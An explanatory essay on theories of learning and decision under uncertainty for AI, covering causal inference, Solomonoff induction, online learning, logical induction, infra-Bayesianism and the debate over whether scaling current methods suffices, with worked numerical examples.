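Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X to the value x, and P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y when X happens to have that value. To calculate the first, he takes a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects, deletes the probability table for the variable that someone has set, and keeps the others. If people cause beeping, the network's joint probability is P(people) × P(beep | people). Switching off the beeper removes the second factor and leaves P(people), which is 50%. If beeping attracts people, the same action removes P(beep) and leaves P(people | silent), which is 20%.

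Observations can sometimes predict the effect of an action when the causal diagram is known. Suppose instead that the robot works near a school, and that beeping and crowds have nothing to do with each other except that both are common during school breaks. People are nearby 90% of the time during breaks and 10% at other times. Breaks take up 20% of the day but account for 80% of the beeps. People are therefore nearby for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, of the beeps. The effect of keeping the beeper on comes from a different average, where z is the time of day:

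P(people | do(beep)) = Σ P(people | beep, z) × P(z)

This gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, the same as if the beeper were off. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three general rules for such calculations. Other researchers proved in 2006 that these rules are sufficient to find the answer whenever the diagram and the observed probabilities determine it.

Each P(Y | do(X = x)) obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, so Pearl isn't asking for new axioms. He adds information about causes, which the observed probabilities don't contain.

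### Is deep learning only curve fitting?

In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, Pearl said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning amounted to curve fitting. He meant that the networks find patterns in observations, like drawing a line through points on a graph, and so can't answer questions about actions. He also argued that machines can't reach human-level intelligence without causal reasoning.

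The beeping robot shows that he is right about networks that learn only from passive observations. But many systems also learn from their own actions. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its moves, and a player of ARC-AGI-3 presses a key to find out what it does. If the delivery robot switches off its beeper at random for a few days, it can learn whether people stay away. Language models learn mostly from text, but that text includes reports of millions of experiments that people carried out. The data for all these systems can therefore contain the information needed to learn causes, though the systems may not learn them well.

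### Why adaptable agents must know causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, a system can't adapt to new conditions without learning anything about causes.

The agent makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on the state of its surroundings. Someone then changes those surroundings by fixing a variable, shifting its value or choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows what the change is but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is the gap between its expected score and that of the best possible policy for those conditions.

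If the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its score. If it has a small regret, its choices give an approximate model that may omit weak causal links. The model's errors grow roughly in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find a policy with low regret.

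An invented example illustrates how the proof extracts a probability from choices. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it waits when people are in its path or goes when they aren't, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter tells it that she will put people in its path with probability r, and will otherwise switch off its beeper. If p is the chance of people being there when the beeper is off, the total chance is

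r + (1 − r)p

A perfect robot goes when this is below 50% and waits when it is above. The experimenter raises r gradually, and the robot changes its choice at r = 37.5%. Solving 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5 gives p = 20%. She has learned, without looking inside the robot's network, that it expects silence to keep people away.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do the same.

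The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every variable in its surroundings, including ones it can't see. It also covers only decisions that don't themselves alter the relevant surroundings, such as classifying a photograph, which excludes most of what a driver does. Richens and Everitt expect that they can remove this restriction, and their later paper with two colleagues, *General agents contain world models* (2025), deals with agents that pursue goals over several steps. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of variables and excludes changes that add a new one, so it doesn't cover the balloon either.

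Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Pearl's supporters can say it shows that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt widely, and add that observed probabilities alone usually can't supply that knowledge. But the result applies to any agent, however it was trained, so people who expect present methods to be enough can argue that a large network that adapts well enough has already learned a causal model, without anyone building one in. Richens and Everitt mention a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions that could never occur in a game.

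The theorem can't settle which side is right, because it describes what a successful agent must have learned but doesn't show that any training method will produce such an agent. If the only data are recordings of the beeping robot, even the largest network can't learn whether the beeps attract people.

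## Predicting without a true model

The engineers could at least write down both explanations of the beeping and find out which was right by turning the beeper off for a few days. A learner is worse off if none of its hypotheses is true. The strongest guarantees for Bayes' rule depend on one of them being true, an assumption theorists call realizability.

Suppose a commuter considers only two hypotheses about his bus, that it is late on 10% of mornings or on 60%, and thinks them equally likely. In fact it is late on 30%. After 250 mornings, 75 of them late, Bayes' rule makes him more than 99.9% sure that the rate is 10%, and more mornings like these will make him surer. He could fix this by adding more rates to his list, but a robot's designers can't list every way a street might work. Some theorists have tried to make the list so long that the truth must be on it, while others have looked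 for useful guarantees that hold even when the truth is missing from it.

### Every program at once

Ray Solomonoff proposed an all-inclusive list in 1964. His learner sees a string of 0s and 1s, which could encode a text or a camera recording. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could have printed the string, and it predicts the next digit as follows:

1. Give every program a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is its length in bits.
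2. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, do the same for 1, and predict in proportion to the totals.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit, a 10-bit one that repeats "01" forever and a 20-bit one that prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the learner gives a 99.9% probability that the next digit is 0. The full sum covers infinitely many programs, but their weights never total more than 1, because no valid program may be the beginning of a longer one.

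This is Bayes' rule with a particular prior. If a program of length L produces the data, the learner never discards that program, so it always assigns the whole string a probability of at least 2<sup>−L</sup>. That probability is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each digit in turn. Each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 50% or less, the product at least halves, which can happen at most L times. A learner facing a 1,000-bit program will therefore make no more than 1,000 such mistakes, however long the string. Solomonoff later proved a similar result for data that involve chance. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared difference between the learner's probabilities and the true ones.

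The guarantee is the best argument that ordinary probability is enough in principle. Nobody has to choose the variables or assume that the data are i.i.d. A program that describes a street with balloons is on the list, so its prior is above zero. The data need only come from some computable probability distribution, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls "a very weak assumption".

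Marcus Hutter extended the method from predictions to decisions in 2000. His idealised agent, AIXI, uses such a mixture to predict the results of its actions, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

### The cost of including everything

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's calculation, because some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Any other predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee must also be incomputable, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes. For any predictor that a computer can run, it is possible to write a program that runs the predictor and then prints whichever digit it gave the lower probability. The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 50%, even though the program producing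 the digits is only slightly longer than the predictor itself.

The weights also depend on the programming language. If a program that translates one language into another takes 1,000 bits, a hypothesis may have 2<sup>1,000</sup> times more weight in one than in the other. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) observes that a bad enough choice of language can make the error bound arbitrarily large. In a language where describing balloons takes a million extra bits, the bound allows a million extra mistakes. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with some languages, AIXI assigns such a high probability to disaster after any unfamiliar action that it never tries one, and so never gets the evidence that would correct it.

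Defenders reply that learners using different languages come to agree as the data accumulate, and that engineers can use computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two replies conflict, because computable approximations lack the universal convergence that the first reply depends on.

Solomonoff induction keeps Kolmogorov's axioms, apart from a technicality. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can total less than 1 before rescaling. No working system performs the full calculation. The closest attempts are small, such as the simplified AIXI that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, which learned to play a version of *Pac-Man*.

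### When the world contains the learner

AIXI is uncomputable but assumes that its environment is computable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain the general problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Realizability requires a learner to be more expressive than its environment, so it fails when the environment includes other agents of similar or greater ability.

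Suppose robots from two companies keep meeting on a narrow bridge, and each tries to learn when the other will give way. Each considers every strategy that fits in a one-megabyte program. But a program that can learn to deal with all those strategies may need two megabytes, and then neither robot's strategy is among those the other considers. Doubling the limit doesn't help if the learning program outgrows the new limit too. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

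In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove that such failures occur, focusing on Joint AIXI, a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) claims to solve the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge the progress but still consider the problem open, because nobody has found a general and natural set of strategies that includes its own learner. Even a full solution of this kind would depend on a reflective oracle, which engineers can't build.

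### Competing with the best forecaster

Online learning theory makes no assumption about where the data come from. It promises only that the learner will do almost as well as the best of a given group of forecasters, which may be people, programs or simple rules. The standard method, exponential weights, works as follows:

1. Give each of N forecasters a weight of 1.
2. Predict the weighted average of their forecasts.
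3. After seeing the outcome, give each forecaster a loss between 0 and 1, and multiply its weight by e<sup>−η × loss</sup>.
4. Return to the second step for the next round.

The number η controls how quickly the weights change. If η is 1 and two forecasters have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, their weights become 0.90 and 0.41, so the better one gets 69% of the vote in the next round. After T rounds, the learner's regret is at most

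(ln N) / η + ηT / 8

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best choice of η reduces this to √((T/2) ln N), as *Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) shows. With 100 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06 and the regret is at most 152. The learner's average loss therefore exceeds the best forecaster's by at most about 0.015 per round.

The proof compares two limits on the total weight. The total can't be less than the best forecaster's own weight, and each round shrinks it by an amount that depends on the learner's loss:

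e<sup>−η × best forecaster's loss</sup> ≤ total weight ≤ N × e<sup>−η × learner's loss + η²T/8</sup>

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound. The only requirement is a loss such as squared error, for which the loss of an averaged forecast is no greater than the average of the forecasters' losses. The bound therefore holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome.

Bayes' rule is a special case. If η is 1 and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome, the third step multiplies that forecaster's weight by p, as Bayes' rule does. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) reports a much better bound for this loss, with regret never exceeding ln N (4.6 for 100 forecasters), however many rounds there are.

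Solomonoff's mixture predicts almost as well as the best program on its list, whatever produces the data. Only the further conclusion that its probabilities approach the true ones requires realizability, meaning that the truth is on the list. The weaker guarantee also held for the commuter, who predicted nearly as well as someone who had believed in the 10% rate from the start, though that person was a bad forecaster.

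### What low regret leaves out

If the best of the 100 forecasters has an average loss of 0.40, the guarantee is that the learner's average loss will be at most 0.415. A learner can therefore have low regret and still predict poorly, as with the robot's late deliveries. If none of the forecasters accounts for balloons, their weighted average won't either.

The comparison also treats the outcomes as fixed. If the robot's choice of route changes where people walk the next day, a forecaster's score on the recorded days doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had followed that forecaster's advice.

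The guarantees become much weaker when a learner sees only the result of its own choice. A weather forecaster's past predictions can all be scored once the weather is known, but a robot that takes one route doesn't learn how long the others would have taken. Kosoy and Pathak note that regret then grows with the square root of the number of options instead of the square root of its logarithm. With a million options and 10,000 rounds, exponential weights would have a regret of at most 263 if the learner saw every option's result. If it saw only the result of the option it chose, it could try at most 1% of them. In reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations, competing with the best strategy in a large class usually takes an impractical amount of data.

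Online learning doesn't change the axioms of probability, and its central guarantee hardly uses them. It has been the most useful of these theories in practice. In the 1990s, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed AdaBoost from exponential weights. AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and Paul Viola and Michael Jones used it in 2001 to detect faces in video. The champion poker programs relied on regret matching, a method closely related to exponential weights.

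### A market in mathematical statements

A learner may also be uncertain because it hasn't yet worked out what follows from what it knows. The axioms of probability don't allow for this, a problem that Graepel's group had avoided in Go. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from a group then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, takes up the general problem. It gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as a statement that implies it. Someone who obeys the axioms must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating it.

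"Logical Induction" instead treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. A theorem-prover slowly settles statements in the background, while computer programs called traders buy and sell shares. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of trading days.

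If the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader who buys every such share gains an average of about 5 cents on each, because roughly a tenth of them pay $1. To meet the criterion, the reasoner has to move its price toward 10 cents. Another trader, without knowing what a statement means, can profit whenever the prices of the statement and its negation don't add up to $1.

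This is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. In the original, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't, so avoiding every possible loss requires knowing all of mathematics. The new criterion protects only against traders with limited time to calculate.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can meet the criterion, using this procedure each day:

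1. Take the first n traders from a list of all the efficient ones, where n is the number of the day.
2. Limit each trader's budget, give later traders smaller shares of the total, and combine all their orders into one.
3. Search for prices at which the combined order would gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, however the statements turn out.
4. Use those prices as the day's probabilities.

The combined trader's total gains can never exceed $1, so no individual trader can make unlimited profits. The third step requires orders that change smoothly with the price. Otherwise, a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" would have no stable price, because traders would buy below 50 cents and sell above it.

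Many good properties follow from this criterion. The probabilities converge, and they eventually reflect patterns among theorems long before the prover proves those theorems. On any given day they may violate Kolmogorov's axioms, but they satisfy the axioms in the limit. Logical induction thus relaxes the axioms for a reasoner with limited time and keeps them as the ideal.

The paper says the algorithm has an "abysmal runtime" and is not meant for practical use. It searches for prices by brute force, and no computable formula can give an upper limit on how long it takes to become nearly sure of a given theorem. The algorithm also has no way to decide which questions to spend time on, and no large working system uses it.

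### One language for logic and probability

Logical induction is part of a much older effort to join logic with probability, which George Boole was pursuing in 1854. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities to be consistent over sentences with "all" and "some", but his definition didn't give McCarthy and Hayes a practical way to choose the probabilities.

In 2006, Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos offered a more practical language, the Markov logic network. It attaches a weight to each logical rule, so breaking a rule makes a situation less probable instead of impossible. If "all birds fly" has a weight of 2, each flightless bird makes a situation e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times less probable than an otherwise identical one in which that bird flies. However, the network needs a node for every way of applying a rule to particular objects, so somebody still has to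 list the objects. Garrabrant and colleagues add that this makes the network unsuitable for reasoning about what complicated programs will do.

Gaifman wanted confidence in an "all" statement to approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more cases. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can approximate beliefs that meet this requirement, satisfy a weak form of consistency, and avoid certainty about anything without proof. Garrabrant's group gave up Gaifman's requirement. Any complete union of logic and probability would also have to give up at least one requirement.

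### Describing only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing another approach, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. Its hypotheses can leave parts of the world undescribed. For example, a robot might hypothesize that the canal path takes between 20 and 25 minutes on average, without specifying what determines the time within that range. Each hypothesis specifies a credal set, and the robot chooses its actions by the worst-case rule.

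This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because at least one partial description on the list must still be true. "The path takes between zero minutes and a day" is very likely to be true, but it guarantees almost nothing. The method is useful only if the list contains a description that is both true and informative.

Kosoy and Appel also changed how an agent updates a credal set. In Raiffa's example, a man planned to keep a ticket on black if a coin landed heads, then paid £5 to swap it for one on red. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the new rule preserves the original plan. For each distribution, the agent carries forward the expected value of the branch that didn't happen. If black has a chance of q, keeping the ticket is worth

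½ × £100q + ½ × £100(1 − q) = £50

whatever q is. (The extra £1 is the same either way.) Swapping is worth ½ × (£33.33 − £5) + ½ × £100(1 − q), which is only £30.83 in the worst case, when q is 2/3. The man therefore keeps his ticket and saves the £5.

### Learning against an adversary

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) analyzes how quickly such an agent can learn. In each round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Regret is the learner's total shortfall from the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. For a large class of problems, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025),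 by Appel and Kosoy, extends the theory to problems with several steps, including hypotheses that predict the results of only one action in each situation.

The 2024 result came with no guarantee that a computer could make the choices in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak supplied one in October 2026 for a special case in which the constraints and rewards are linear. The simplest version of their method works in blocks of rounds:

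1. Keep a region that represents the average outcomes considered possible for each option, starting with a very small one.
2. If the region contains no outcome for some option, try that option. Otherwise, choose the option whose worst outcome in the region is best.
3. Repeat the choice for a whole block and average the results, to reduce noise.
4. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

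The learner never has to find out about bad outcomes that the adversary could cause but doesn't. This version's regret grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>, and a more refined version achieves √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, those rates are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient method for much richer descriptions of the world would need further restrictions.

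### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In their main test, one option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that they were in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to this.

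| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly mistaken prior caused, but its caution lost it points when nearly every world was safe. The riskier option gains 0.4 points per round in a safe world and, judging from the regret figures, loses about 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian who gave risky worlds more than about a 4% chance would also avoid that option, so the comparison doesn't show that avoiding the disaster required new axioms.

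Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 only if the predictor forecast that the agent would leave the $1. Taking only the opaque box is the better policy when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent followed that policy. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

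Infra-Bayesianism changes the axioms moderately, making ordinary probability a special case. When Aryal's group gave their agent a single distribution instead of a set of them, its choices matched a Bayesian's exactly. No large working system uses the theory. The 2026 agent handles only small problems in which one choice doesn't affect the next situation, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

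## Whether present methods will scale: the dispute since 2019

Solomonoff's mixture and infra-Bayesian agents exist as theories or small demonstrations. The systems that millions of people use are neural networks trained with more and more computing power, and some researchers expect this approach to handle open-ended uncertainty too. Critics think something is missing but disagree with one another about what it is, and few of them think it is a theory of probability.

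### Sutton's lesson and his own conclusion

Optimists often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress levels off, and as computing gets cheaper, other researchers overtake with search or learning. This happened in chess in 1997 and in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

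In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss on new text fell in proportion to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much (2<sup>20</sup>). On kinds of text unlike the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell at almost the same rate. This is good evidence for the "no new theory" reading, because the loss is −log p, a score for ordinary probabilities. However, the other texts were mostly books and web pages about the same world, and an average loss can hide rare failures, as KataGo's did.

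Sutton himself considers language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite stock of human writing.

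Sutton's main reason is what he and Javed, his former student, call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents with minds of their own. Realizability failed for the same reason when two robots tried to learn each other's strategies. Sutton concludes that an agent must use rough approximations suited to the part of the world it is in and keep revising them. Current language models can't do this in his sense, because their adjustable numbers stay fixed while people use them.

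The interviewer objected that several self-driving companies had successfully trained their cars mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to notice and correct each difference between the simulation and the road. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and fix it from experience.

Standard networks trained on one task after another forget the old tasks, and they can also lose the ability to learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this loss of ability in 2024 by training a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Resetting a few little-used parts of the network to random values at regular intervals kept it able to learn.

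Sutton's proposed design, OaK, would go further. The agent would set itself sub-problems, learn a way of acting to solve each one, learn to predict where each way of acting leads, and plan with those predictions. The abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, adds that every adjustable number would have its own learning rate, which the agent would also learn. According to The Tech, Sutton said at MIT that he could not show large-scale examples because reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet.

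The best reply to Sutton is that a model can learn without changing its parameters. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games from its record of play and its own notes. Learning this way may be enough for a task of a few hours, but this result doesn't show that notes can replace years of experience in a job. Sutton's position fits the "new results within the axioms" reading, because he wants better learning algorithms and his agents still maximise ordinary expected reward.

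### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also from 2019, François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

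Suppose two programs each start with 1 unit of built-in knowledge and reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 10. If one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 99, they score 5 and 0.1 respectively. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would work, so nobody can calculate them exactly, as with Solomonoff's prediction.

Chollet therefore built a practical test, ARC, made up of puzzles on coloured grids, each with about three worked examples. Language models did very badly on it for years. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet accepted this as real adaptation to new tasks, but argued that it came from searching for a solution during the test, and that a larger GPT-4 could not have matched the result.

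Chollet still distinguishes skill from learning, and in 2026 he applied this distinction to the software that developers used with ARC-AGI-3. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop started a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with a search for programs.

The success of later models weakens any claim that neural networks can't learn new tasks from a few examples. Chollet can answer that his formula also counts the experience a model gained in training, which may include many similar puzzles. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to check. Either way, his complaint is about learning algorithms and how to test them, so it also fits the "new results within the axioms" reading.

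### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, came closer to blaming the mathematics. They argued that machine learning's standard formal problems exclude Knightian uncertainty by definition. They define robustness to such uncertainty as the ability to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

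Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which an agent usually tries to maximise the expected value of

G = R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ²R<sub>3</sub> + …

where R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The usual formulation assumes that the world in which the agent will work is the same as the one in training and will stay the same. The agent gains nothing by preparing for anything else.
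2. Discounting hides distant consequences. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its value, so an accident that costs 10,000 points counts for less than half a point today. A γ of 0.999 keeps 37%, but values closer to 1 can slow learning.
3. Training treats episodes as separate. A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly sooner pays no penalty, because the next episode begins with the motors as good as new.
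4. Expected reward ignores variation. A taxi that takes 40 minutes, give or take 5, scores the same as one that takes 40 minutes, give or take 20.
5. Researchers have ways to relax each assumption, but someone must then specify what may vary. Robust methods need a range of disturbances, and methods that learn how to learn need a family of training tasks. The experimenter still has to anticipate the unknowns.

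Lehman and colleagues conclude that training an agent intensively on such a problem can make the agent more fragile in the open world, because it learns to rely on the problem's assumptions.

The first four steps describe common choices, and designers can make others. They can treat a robot's whole working life as one episode, include motor wear in the robot's state, and penalise variable results. They can even represent changing rules with fixed mathematics by making the current rules part of the state. The fifth step is much harder to answer, because designers who do this must list the rules that might apply. Savage met the same difficulty when he tried to say how a person should choose a small world. This difficulty limits any model that starts from a list of possibilities, but it doesn't show that Kolmogorov's axioms are wrong.

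### The unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses the size and thickness of a mushroom's cap to decide whether to eat it. In training, the agent's neural network learns a boundary between edible and deadly species. The agent then finds a new species whose measurements resemble those of edible mushrooms, and the network labels it edible. A sensible agent would leave the mushroom alone, because the species is new and a mistake could be fatal.

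A Bayesian can justify the same caution. Suppose a meal is worth 1 point, death costs 1,000 points, and p is the probability that the mushroom is deadly. Eating it has an expected value of

(1 − p) − 1,000p = 1 − 1,001p

so the agent should eat it only if p is below about 0.1%. The network's mistake is to be far too sure, which is a failure of calibration. Still, the example raises a real problem for the Bayesian. The decision depends on whether the risk is above or below one in a thousand, and data on other species can't establish that without an assumption about how species are related.

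Lehman and colleagues anticipate the reply that the agent needs a better measure of its uncertainty. They point out that small differences in appearance can matter a great deal, so the measure may not show that the mushroom is new. Even if it does, the right response depends on the situation. It is safe to refuse a mushroom, but not to stop a car in the middle of a motorway whenever it meets something new.

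### Many bets, and a filter

The dominant approach, which they call "anticipate-and-train", is to collect examples, add the variations people can think of, train one system, and release it. Their alternative is "diversify-and-filter", which they see in evolution, science and market competition. A population keeps producing different ways to survive, and unexpected events remove the ones that fail. Zebra mussels evolved elsewhere, but they spread rapidly in the Great Lakes after arriving from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s.

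An invented example shows when the filter works. Half of 1,000 lineages have a 90% chance of surviving each shock, and the other half have a 50% chance. After five shocks, about 295 of the hardier kind remain and 16 of the others, so 95% of the survivors are hardy. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. If someone starts with a 50% belief that a lineage is hardy and sees it survive five shocks, the belief becomes

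0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> / (0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>) = 95%

So the filtering resembles ordinary Bayesian learning, but the diversifying differs because mutation adds possibilities that were not already under consideration, which Bayes' rule can't do. The filter also depends on the next shock favouring the same traits as the earlier ones, so even a long-surviving group can die out, as trilobites did after flourishing for more than 200 million years.

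Evolution has kept life as a whole going, but most species are extinct, and a company can't release a thousand designs of delivery robot and wait for accidents to remove the bad ones. Lehman and colleagues suggest doing much of this selection in training. Researchers could find many different solutions to ordinary tasks, then discard those that fail on unusual cases that people or language models devise. They could also present training text in the order people wrote it, so that competing models repeatedly face later text they haven't seen. Both proposals are testable, though the first still depends on somebody imagining the unusual cases.

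They would like a mathematical account of what makes a situation qualitatively new, or of the idea that a strategy that has lasted a long time is likely to last longer. Such an account could lead to new results, or conceivably new axioms. But they also suggest that handling the unknown may lie "beyond precise formalization", since evolution managed it without any formal theory. That suggestion doesn't call for a new theory of probability, or for any theory.

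### Broad training as a reply

Lehman and colleagues, who argue that machine learning ignores Knightian uncertainty, acknowledge the objection that language models are still useful outside their training data. They answer that text from the whole internet covers so many situations that most requests resemble something in it. They expect models to fail on requests that don't, and cite invented references, agents whose small errors accumulate, and successful attempts to trick models into breaking their rules.

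They also recognise that a model may learn to adapt from examples in its prompt, and that its training text includes Knight's writings and many people's reasoning about the unknown. They doubt this is enough, because a model can produce fluent reasoning that doesn't account for unknowns.

Events since January 2025 have weakened some of their examples. They used ARC to illustrate how hard it is to acquire new skills, but models have since learned the harder games of ARC-AGI-3. They also doubted that a car trained in one country could drive in another, but Wayve's system has since adapted with only a little local driving.

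Lehman and colleagues call the failures of current models "a moving target", which is fair but makes their thesis hard to test. Whenever a model handles a new situation, they can say that its training covered something similar. To prevent this, researchers would have to choose the situations, and state how much similarity to the training data is allowed, before seeing the results.

### Energy scores instead of probabilities

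Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to how systems represent their predictions. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he recommended giving up probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones. An energy function F(x, y) gives a low number when y fits well with x and a high number when it doesn't. Here x might be a video so far and y a possible continuation. If the system needs probabilities, it can calculate them as follows:

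P(y | x) = e<sup>−F(x, y)</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>−F(x, y′)</sup> over every possible y′)

The denominator is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible outcome. Even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white squares has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible versions, too many for any computer to go through. An energy-based system avoids the sum. It is trained to give low energy to what actually happened and higher energy to other outcomes, since a network that gave everything zero energy would be useless. To choose an action, it searches for one whose predicted results have a low penalty.

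Energies can also keep information that softmax discards. In the earlier example, softmax gave "box" 98% whether the scores were 4 and 0 or −6 and −10. If energy is the score with its sign reversed, the second pair has much higher energies, which may be a sign that the object is neither a box nor a dog. Weitang Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that a measure based on energy detected unfamiliar photographs better than softmax confidence did. But a classifier's usual training affects only the differences between scores, so a balloon won't necessarily get high energies.

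The main objection to energy scores is that they have no natural units. If "the child stays on the kerb" has an energy of 3 and "the child runs out" has an energy of 5, the scores show that the first is more plausible, but not whether the risk of the second is 1% or 12%. The robot may need that probability to decide whether to slow down. Calibrating the energies against outcomes would largely turn them back into probabilities.

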